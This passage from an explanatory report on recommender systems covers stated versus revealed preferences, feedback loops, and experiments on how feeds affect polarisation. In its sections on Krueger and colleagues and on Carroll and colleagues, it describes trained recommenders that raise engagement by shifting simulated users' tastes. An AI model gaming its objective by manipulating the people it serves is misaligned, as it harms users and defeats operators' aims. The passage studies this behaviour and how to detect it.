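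This argument implies that a platform must do more than the two-system model requires. In that model, system 2 already has preferences, and the platform has to discover them. But if people form their second-order desires by reflecting, some users may not yet have the preference the platform is trying to measure, and a better survey will not find it. For a similar reason, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, recommends that feeds help users reflect as well as giving them controls. Its participants clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts an ideal feed should put first. They also judged the balance of the feed as a whole, which a reaction to a single post cannot express.

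When a platform asks people what they want, answers are scarce, and people may answer a different question from the one it meant to ask. In the news study, concerns about what other people ought to see influenced participants' views, and it is not obvious that a personal feed should reflect those concerns. Some answers also describe what people wish they wanted. If a user asks for more foreign news and then skips all of it, the platform could conclude either that she lacks willpower or that she was wrong about her own tastes. The model rests on the assumption that people's reflective preferences are the right ones. This is reasonable for someone trying to eat fewer potato chips, but less so for someone who feels she ought to enjoy opera.

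### An audit of Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how closely Twitter's engagement ranking matched what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. For a comparison without engagement ranking, the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated partisanship, hostility to the other side and how the tweet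 made them feel about each side.

The team registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the main differences between Twitter's feed and the chronological one. The units are standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| **Anger expressed, all tweets** | +0.47 |
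| **Anger expressed, political tweets** | +0.75 |
| **Anger the reader felt, all tweets** | +0.27 |
| **Happiness the reader felt, all tweets** | +0.12 |
| **Partisanship** | +0.24 |
| **Hostility to the reader's political opponents** | +0.24 |
| **Reader's view of those opponents** | −0.17 |
| **Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets** | +0.06 |
| **Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets** | −0.18 |

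Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so these results do not show that engagement ranking generally gives people things they don't want. For political tweets, however, the algorithm picked angrier ones, and participants liked its picks less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. An operator looking only at time spent would have judged the feed a success and missed the problem with political tweets.

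Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. For each participant, they scored roughly 20 tweets by the participant's answers (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than Twitter's, and more happiness.

Users had asked for a more pleasant feed, and the new one was more pleasant partly because it showed them less from people they disagreed with. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Compared with Twitter's feed, the new one made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

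This may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement increased exposure to the user's own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. The effect may also depend on how the feed breaks ties. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets a user had rated equally by favouring those without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and tweets from the user's own side did not displace other tweets.

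The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts from political opponents. Nobody scrolled through the simulated feed, so the audit could not measure how much viewing time an operator would lose by switching. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 percent, compared with 43 percent). The chronological feed partly reflected the algorithm's influence, since Twitter's recommendations had helped shape whom people followed.

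### Other objectives

An operator can drop a signal altogether, as the European Commission has demanded that TikTok do with viewing time. More often, operators decide what to add to the sum that the recommender maximises.

Survey answers are scarce, but a platform can still use them in the score. It asks a small share of users whether they wanted to see a post, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and gives the predicted answer its own weight. According to JOPR, X's code has a place for an occasional survey at position 12 in the feed, though that alone does not show that the answers affect the ranking. Another design uses passive signals such as viewing time only to the extent that they agree with users' stated preferences and help predict them. In both designs, the model will reproduce any flaws in the answers, including users' preference for hearing from their own side. Milli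 and colleagues say the belief that such methods improve outcomes for individuals and society is largely untested.

Long-term retention, meaning whether users still come back weeks or months later, can be measured without asking them anything. The two-system model gives a reason to prefer it to session length, because impulse can keep a user scrolling but system 2 decides whether to open the app. Agarwal and colleagues used this idea to design a recommender that learns from when users return. But retention takes a long time to measure, and it is hard to tell whether a video someone saw in January is why she still uses the app in March. People may also return out of habit. Milli and colleagues assumed that platforms test their algorithms for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back, so they expected Twitter's feed to make readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. Readers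 did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Quality ratings measure the item itself rather than the user's response to it. Human raters could score posts for accuracy or usefulness, but not millions of posts a day, so some researchers use language models. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labelled how strongly each tweet expressed various values, and participants chose which values their feed should favour. The order of tweets in the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with their order in the engagement feed, which gave more prominence to individualistic values. Engagement ranking evidently did not reflect the values that participants chose, but the lack of correlation does not show that they would be more satisfied with the new feed after a month of using it.

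Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90 percent of one political camp and 30 percent of the other approve of one post, while 55 percent of each camp approve of a second post. If the camps are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, at 60 percent against 55. A simple bridging score could use the lower of each post's two approval rates, which would put the second post ahead by 55 to 30. Supporters hope that bridging can reverse political polarisation (ncase, 2025, *Signal Boost Autumn 2025*), but testing this requires experiments on live feeds.

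Bridging partly solves the problem with Milli's simulated feed, since a post cannot do well by pleasing only the reader's own side. But the operator has to decide which division to bridge, and a feed that bridges left and right may do nothing for a conflict between religious groups. Approval across camps is also a poor test of accuracy. A true report of wrongdoing by one party's leader may score badly because that party's supporters dislike it, so the operator may still need a separate weight for quality.

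## Checking for feedback loops

A recommender learns from responses to items it picked itself, whatever objective its operator chooses, so its log reflects its own past choices as well as users' tastes. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) explains that this feedback loop makes past rankings look better matched to users' preferences than they were, and that the next model then learns from the biased data.

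### Equal tastes, unequal clicks

Suppose a woman likes camping videos and cooking videos equally and clicks on the same fraction of each. Her video app starts by crediting each topic with one click. After that it shows each topic in proportion to its clicks so far. If camping has $a$ clicks and cooking has $b$, the chance that her next click goes to camping is

$$P(\text{camping}) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

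Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. A person draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

The chance that her first two clicks both go to camping is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both go to cooking is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The pattern continues, so that after $n$ clicks every possible split has the same probability:

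$$P(k \text{ of } n \text{ clicks on camping}) = \binom{n}{k} \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

In the long run, camping's share of her clicks is therefore equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Even though she likes camping and cooking equally, one of them ends up with more than 80 percent of her clicks in 40 percent of cases, split evenly between the two topics.

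Much of this comes from luck in the first few clicks. If the app started with ten clicks for each topic, the chance of such a lopsided result would fall from 40 percent to about 0.3 percent.

The outcome also depends on how strongly the app favours the item with the most clicks. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) discusses a recommendation model in which an item's chance of getting the next click is proportional to its number of past clicks raised to a power $q$. The table applies that rule to a user who has given one topic 80 percent of her clicks.

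| Rule | Leading topic's share of the next showings | Long-run result with equal tastes |
|---|---|---|
| **q = 0.5** | 67% | Even split |
| **q = 1** | 80% | Any split, equally likely |
| **q = 2** | 94% | One topic gets all further clicks |
| **Always show the leader** | 100% | Locked in after the first click |

*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) uses nearly the same rule as the row for q = 1. Its simulated recommender offers each type of video in proportion to its share of the user's history, and the simulated users always follow the recommendations. Real users also search, and the study cites a figure from YouTube's product chief that recommendations accounted for around 70 percent of clicks in 2018.

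A user's own searches weaken the loop. If 30 percent of the woman's clicks came from her searches, split evenly between the two topics, the share of her clicks on each topic would drift slowly back to half. If one topic had 80 percent of her clicks after the first 100, it would still have 65 percent on average after 1,000.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives content recommendation as an example. Such forecasts can also make themselves wrong, as when a warning of heavy traffic leads drivers to take another road. Ideally, a detector of suicidal posts would make its own predictions wrong too, because its alarms are meant to prevent what it predicts.

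Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes performative risk, which drops that assumption. In symbols,

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z; \theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ is its loss on an example $z$, and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of examples that arises once the model is in use. Operators usually deal with a shift in the data by retraining, which produces another shift, and so on.

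Retraining does not help in the urn example. When the split is 80 to 20, the app correctly predicts that four clicks in five will go to camping, and when the split is even, it correctly predicts half. The app is accurate at every possible split, so its accuracy gives the operator no warning. King and Mertens argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a self-fulfilling prophecy produces no error signal, which makes it hard to correct and hard to hold anyone accountable for. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, and shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

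This weakens a common defence of recommenders, that they estimate what users prefer and then give them more of it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that the defence is defective because research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. The urn adds a practical difficulty, because an operator could point to the woman's log and claim that she prefers camping, even though most of the evidence for that preference came from the operator's own choices.

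If she enjoys every clip and doesn't care about variety, she is no worse off with 80 percent camping than with an even split. But even though she likes what the app shows her, the operator can't say that it shows her mostly camping because she likes camping more. The operator also can't tell from the log whether she would have liked a third topic better than either.

### Other ways the data can tilt

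In the urn model, the user's taste never changes and only the log is biased. Real users' tastes may change too. People tend to like things more after merely encountering them, although they can also tire of what once pleased them. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, studies mathematically how a user's interests might narrow towards the recommended content. Its main assumption, according to Facebook (2021), where several of the researchers worked, is that users drift slightly towards recommendations that fit their existing tastes and away from the rest. The paper works out what would follow from that drift, but does not measure whether real users drift this way.

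The remedy depends on whether only the log is biased or the woman's taste has changed. If only the log is biased, she would click on both topics equally when shown them equally often, and the operator could correct the data. If her taste has changed, she would still click more on camping, and correcting the log would not restore her old taste.

A system may also gain by making users easier to predict. If an operator scores a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the score will rise if the system gets better at predicting, but also if its choices narrow readers' interests or drive away readers who are hard to predict. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever scores well.

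### When training rewards a change in the users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learning systems improve their scores by changing their own future data. They call the incentive to do this "hidden" if a system could score better this way but does not learn to. The incentive would normally be hidden from a recommender trained only on the current click, because the benefit comes later.

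The researchers tested whether changing the training method could expose it. They used population-based training, which runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and slightly alters the learners' settings, without changing how they are scored.

In one test, a learner could give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. The researchers set it to maximise only the current reward, so it should never have made this trade. Ordinary learners almost never did. With population-based training and a large population, learners often made the trade, because those that had made it earlier were collecting their gains when the method compared scores. Another method, Q-learning, kept making the trade in three of five runs without any such comparison. It tended to repeat its last action, so making the trade often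 coincided with receiving the full point from the previous one.

The team then built a toy news recommender. Each article shown in the top position raised simulated readers' interest in its topic, and readers became more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further and changed the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only with recommenders more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity to change their readers.

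Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift in tastes into the simulation, so their result is about training methods and cannot show how easily real readers' tastes change. They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner between separate groups of users so that it does not benefit from changes it caused. Context swapping worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

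Running several recommenders for weeks and keeping the one with the best engagement is similar to population-based training. Krueger and colleagues did not study this practice, but by the same reasoning it would favour a version that had made its users more predictable. Comparing versions on a fixed log avoids this problem because the user behaviour in the log can no longer change.

### Estimating changes in taste before launch

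*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before launching a new recommender, operators estimate how it would change users' preferences. They first train a model on a log of the lists users saw and the items they chose, so that it can estimate a user's current preferences and predict the next choice. They can then simulate users by having the new recommender produce a list, predicting a choice with the model, adding that choice to the history, and repeating the process.

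The operator also needs some way to judge the predicted changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues flag large departures from baselines they consider reasonably safe, without trying to define which changes are good. In one baseline, preferences stay as they were at the start. In another, they develop as they would under a recommender that picks items at random, which the researchers call a "natural" shift.

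Their penalised recommender maximises the sum over time of

$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Here $\hat r_t(u)$ is the engagement value that the item chosen at step $t$ would have for someone with preferences $u$. The user's current preferences are $u_t$, the initial ones are $u_0$, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ are those the user would have developed under random recommendations. The constants $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ weight the added terms. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

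The table shows average results for 1,000 simulated users, with training on the users' true behaviour. Totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under "natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-term** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| **Long-term** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| **Long-term, penalised** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

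The unpenalised long-term recommender achieved the most engagement, but it did so by shifting users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. What they ended up choosing had no value by their original preferences. The penalised version's high total is unsurprising, because it trained on the same three measures. It is more useful to know that the penalty reduced engagement by 30 percent.

A real operator would not know users' true preferences and would have to rely on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders that way, the model estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised one, whose true total was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised one, whose true total was 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the worse one was more than twice the true value. An operator could use such estimates to compare recommenders, but not to certify that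 one is safe.

All of this depends on the simulated users, who adopted whatever preferences were convenient given what they expected to see. The researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from shifting preferences. They say that not every real setting will create this incentive and that real people probably change in more complex ways. The method also assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. Two recommenders could produce the same clicks through different combinations of taste and impulse, and with the wrong rule, the method would confuse the two.

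### A loop on a real platform

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports evidence from real users. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so this was a tiny change.

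The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18.5 percent of the first group and 2.3 percent of the second received a reminder. Night use was 14.75 percent higher in the first group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks. Night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

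The feeds also changed over those eight weeks, with games taking up a 3.9 percent larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group and books a 2.4 percent smaller share. Topics that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign generally gained the most. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign acted as forced exploration. The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and those users' responses to the reminders corrected this.

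The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the lasting increase, but how it did so is less certain. Luo and colleagues considered whether the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, and measured what the feed offered separately from how often users played it. Both changed, and users played a larger fraction of what they saw in almost every category. But a recommender that learns from clicks would also change the feed if the campaign had altered users' tastes or got them into the habit of staying up. Celebrity content gained only 0.6 percent after the campaign, much less than games, which counts slightly against the idea that the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities.

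The platform had set out to get people to sleep, so even if the explanation is right, a feed that better matches their tastes does not necessarily benefit them.

### Checks an operator can run

The most direct check is random exposure, in which the operator fills a small share of places at random and compares the clicks there with clicks in the normal feed. *DPR* (2023) explains that under random recommendations every item has the same chance of being shown, so the system's earlier predictions do not affect the data. If the woman who likes both topics gives camping 80 percent of her clicks in the normal feed but half in the random places, the feed produced the difference. If her clicks in the random places move towards camping over several months, her taste has probably changed. The operator should follow the same users throughout, since an average can also change when some people leave.

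Large platforms can run tests of this kind by randomly changing what users are shown. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix replaced a random selection of recommendations with titles from a chosen category, such as films or unscripted shows. However, the experiment measured how recommendations affect choices rather than whether a loop develops over time.

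Random exposure has the usual drawback of exploration, and it covers a large catalogue poorly. A million random showings reach at most 1 percent of 100 million items. The check works better for groups than for individuals, because with 100 clicks from one person, the standard error on an even split is five percentage points. It also measures people's current tastes, which years of recommendations may already have shaped.

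A less demanding option is to correct the existing log for exposure by dividing each click by the probability that the system would show that item. Suppose the feed gives camping 800 of 1,000 places and cooking 200, and the woman clicks on a tenth of each. The log contains 80 clicks on camping and 20 on cooking. Dividing by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 100 for both, which matches her equal interest in the two.

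*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) tested a correction of this kind on a simulated recommender of academic papers that was repeatedly retrained on its own results. The share of recommended papers from outside the user's field fell with each round of retraining without the correction, but stayed stable with it.

The correction cannot help with items that had no chance of appearing, since they have no clicks to adjust. It is unstable for rarely shown items, because a single click on something with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing counts as a thousand clicks. The operator also has to know the probabilities, including the chance that a user noticed an item far down the list, and should record them when the items are shown, because each round's exposure depends on the rounds before it. Finally, the correction treats clicks as evidence of taste, so if the recommender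 has changed what the user likes, the corrected log will reflect the new taste.

An operator can also track diversity over time. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, point out that researchers mostly measure diversity at isolated moments, although a loop may narrow recommendations gradually. The result also depends on whose diversity the operator measures. Suppose four people each watch a different topic, and a new recommender leads them all to watch the same two topics. Each person's viewing has become more diverse, but the group now watches two topics instead of four. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that some studies find this pattern, while others find that individuals' choices narrow.

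Averages can completely hide a feedback loop. If a million people who liked both topics equally used the app in the urn example, camping's average share would stay at about 50 percent even as individual users moved towards one topic or the other. To detect the loop, the operator has to look at how widely users differ. But diversity measures cannot show whether the loop caused a user's viewing to narrow, because viewing also narrows when people find something they love.

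A holdout group without a feature can show whether the feature caused a change, but the comparison has to last long enough. If Luo and colleagues had stopped measuring when the campaign ended, they would have missed eight weeks of extra night use. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) lists short observation periods among the common limits of online experiments, and notes that simulations avoid these limits only by making assumptions that may not hold for real users.

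A holdout also shows only the total effect, so it can't separate a biased log from a change in taste unless the operator adds random exposure to both groups. If both groups share one model, the model applies what it learns from users who have the feature to those who don't. This makes the groups more alike, and the comparison understates the loop's effect. The operator can avoid this by training a separate model on the holdout's data alone, but that model will have much less data, which may cause some of the difference between the groups.

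## Testing what a feed does to its users

A video platform can tell from its logs that people watch more late at night after a change to the feed, but not whether they went to bed angry or now think worse of people who vote differently. To find that out, testers have to ask users, and ideally also assign the feeds at random. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that give the tester the most control.

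| Method | Who can run it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A/B test** | The platform | How a change to the feed affects behaviour, even slightly | Opinions and mood, unless the platform adds a survey |
| **Experiment with a platform** | Outside researchers whom the platform lets in | How the real ranking affects behaviour and opinions | Questions the platform does not agree to study |
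| **Browser extension** | Researchers with willing participants | How a ranking of the researchers' own design affects people | Phone apps |
| **Test accounts** | Anyone | What the system recommends after a given pattern of behaviour | How a person would react |
| **Donated data** | Researchers with willing participants | What real users saw and did | Whether the feed caused what they did |

An A/B test splits users at random between two versions of a system and compares how the two groups behave. The live tests at Tencent and JD were A/B tests.

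### How small an effect a test can find

Most of the experiments on political feeds measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. Researchers usually ask for ratings on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A feed is only one influence on such feelings, so its effect is likely to be small, and a small study can easily miss it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment needs roughly

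$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,(1-\rho^2)}{\delta^2}$$

people in each of two groups, where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answers before and after the experiment.

If the researchers survey people only once, $\rho$ drops out of the formula. Detecting an effect of 0.2 then requires about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.03 requires 17,400. If they also survey people beforehand and the correlation between the two surveys is 0.8, the number needed to detect an effect of 0.03 falls to 6,300 per group. A platform that puts a million users in each group can detect an effect of 0.004 without an earlier survey. A finding of "no significant effect" therefore means little unless the reader knows the smallest effect the study could have detected.

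### Turning the algorithm off at Meta

During the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of outside academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One of them, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved a random group of consenting users from the default ranking to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). But the users' polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

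The other experiments kept the algorithm and removed part of what it served. One removed all reshared posts, which cut political news and left some participants knowing less about current events, but did not detectably change their opinions. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users that cut posts from sources sharing the user's politics by about a third. None of the eight measures of attitudes changed. The project's most recent paper, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports cutting content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70 percent, again without a measurable effect on attitudes. The average user had seen little of this content before the experiment, because exposure was concentrated among a few users.

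These are good experiments, and they are evidence against the idea that a platform could calm its users within months by switching to a chronological feed. But for the experiments published in 2023, the 95 percent confidence intervals on affective polarisation extend about 0.03 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so they could have missed a smaller effect. The participants were also unusual. Only 1.3 percent of the people who saw the invitation to the reshare study accepted it, and the study's control group spent 73 percent more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the US.

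A much-discussed objection is that, for part of the study, the chronological feed was compared with an algorithmic feed that had unusually little misinformation. In early November 2020, partway through the experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to push down untrustworthy news. Researchers led by Chhandak Bagchi estimate that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24 percent, Courthouse News reports. The changes make the findings about content hard to generalise, but they do less to explain why attitudes stayed the same, because they should have widened the gap in misinformation between the two feeds.

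The experiments also changed the feeds of only a few people, while everyone else, including the people who wrote the posts, kept the usual ranking. If a ranking rewards angry posts, politicians may write more of them, and users in both groups will then see them. Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological-feed experiment could not capture such effects. Nor can any other test that treats only a few users, including an ordinary A/B test.

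Michael Wagner, the academic appointed to observe Meta's collaboration with the researchers, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. All the participants had also used the platforms' algorithms before the experiments began, and taking an algorithm away may not undo the effects it had when they first used it.

### Turning the algorithm on at X

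In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants had chosen the chronological feed. The team paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Researchers can run this kind of experiment without the platform's help, but only if the platform lets users choose their feed.

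The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each column compares people who had to switch feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 users) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 users) |
|---|---|---|
| **Engagement** | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| **Conservative policy priorities** | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| **Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable** | +0.08 | 0.00 |
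| **Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine** | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| **Partisanship and affective polarisation** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Low well-being** | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2 percent called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

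A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 20 percent more conservative posts and 3 percent more liberal posts. It also showed 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations.

People who tried the algorithm began to follow conservative activists it showed them. Gauthier and colleagues think switching it off did so little because these people kept seeing the activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed. Their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If the same thing happened on Facebook, Meta's experiments would have found no effect even if the algorithm had earlier had one.

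That is a plausible reply to the null results, but it rests on comparing two kinds of user. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for these differences, but the groups may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they like to control what they read. The effects appear to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably. X has also rebuilt its ranking since 2023, so the direction of the effect may have changed.

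### Reordering other people's feeds

A browser extension lets researchers change one thing about a feed, whereas switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how the extension intercepts posts on their way to the user's screen and reorders them in real time.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X to move hostile political posts up or down. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025 under a new title, but the figures here come from the preprint. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. They made up about a tenth of what participants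 saw before the intervention.

Two experiments, each with its own control group, ran for ten days in the summer of 2024. The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. In the first experiment, with 727 people, the extension then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random part of the group. In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

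| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure compared with control** | −91% | +23% |
| **Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100)** | +2.1 (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| **Anger while scrolling (0–100)** | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| **Sadness while scrolling (0–100)** | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Three-quarters of the participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of engagement.

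The two effects on warmth are almost the same size, even though one change in exposure was about four times as large as the other. Adding a few hostile posts may have as much effect as removing many, or the true effects may differ and the intervals may be too wide to show it. Both intervals only just exclude zero. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the participants' feeds were already full of politics, that the election campaign was intensifying, and that a short study measures short-term effects.

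A much longer experiment came next. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave 9,386 adults in the US either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Their extension covered Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The team chose three of the five rankings through a competition among researchers:

- One ranking moved posts up if a classifier found signs of compassion, curiosity or reasoning in them.
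- A second did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that break political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- The last inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, on topics that matched the user's interests.

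Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the US, so the reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth. Other interventions, mostly one-off exercises, have reduced the gap by 5.4 points on average. It is doubtful that those gains last, whereas a platform can leave a new ranking in place indefinitely.

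Two rankings had individually significant effects: the news ranking (0.044) and the second ranking, which combined compassion with less outrage (0.042). The experiment is a first test of bridging-based ranking on live feeds, and the results are lukewarm. Promoting constructive posts had no significant effect unless the ranking also demoted hostile ones, and neither did showing posts chosen to please both parties. However, all five estimates are in the same direction, and the experiment could not reliably distinguish between the effects of the first two rankings.

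Reports of good experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the news and the stereotype-breaking posts. Time spent on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. A less divisive feed therefore doesn't always reduce viewing time, at least for these participants on their desktop computers.

There is reason for caution about the polarisation result of 0.027, which is significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, 40 percent of such experiments would still find at least one effect significant at the 5 percent level. Attrition was also heavy, with responses falling from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the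 people who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

Stray and colleagues find the similar result in Piccardi's experiment reassuring. Piccardi's team reported warmth towards the other party, while Stray's reported the gap between the parties, but it is still encouraging that both experiments found effects in the expected direction. Their results are also compatible with Meta's, because Meta's experiments could have missed an effect of about 0.027.

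### Choosing videos on a copy of YouTube

Outside researchers cannot easily reorder YouTube's recommendations over a long period, so Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, using real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

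In the first three experiments, each participant saw an opening video and then picked the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just seen. The others got two from each side of the issue. Participants with firm views always began with a video they would agree with, and moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. A typical session lasted 23 minutes.

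The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. They raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12 points. They had a much weaker effect on opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), almost all the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 towards the conservative end and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 in the same direction.

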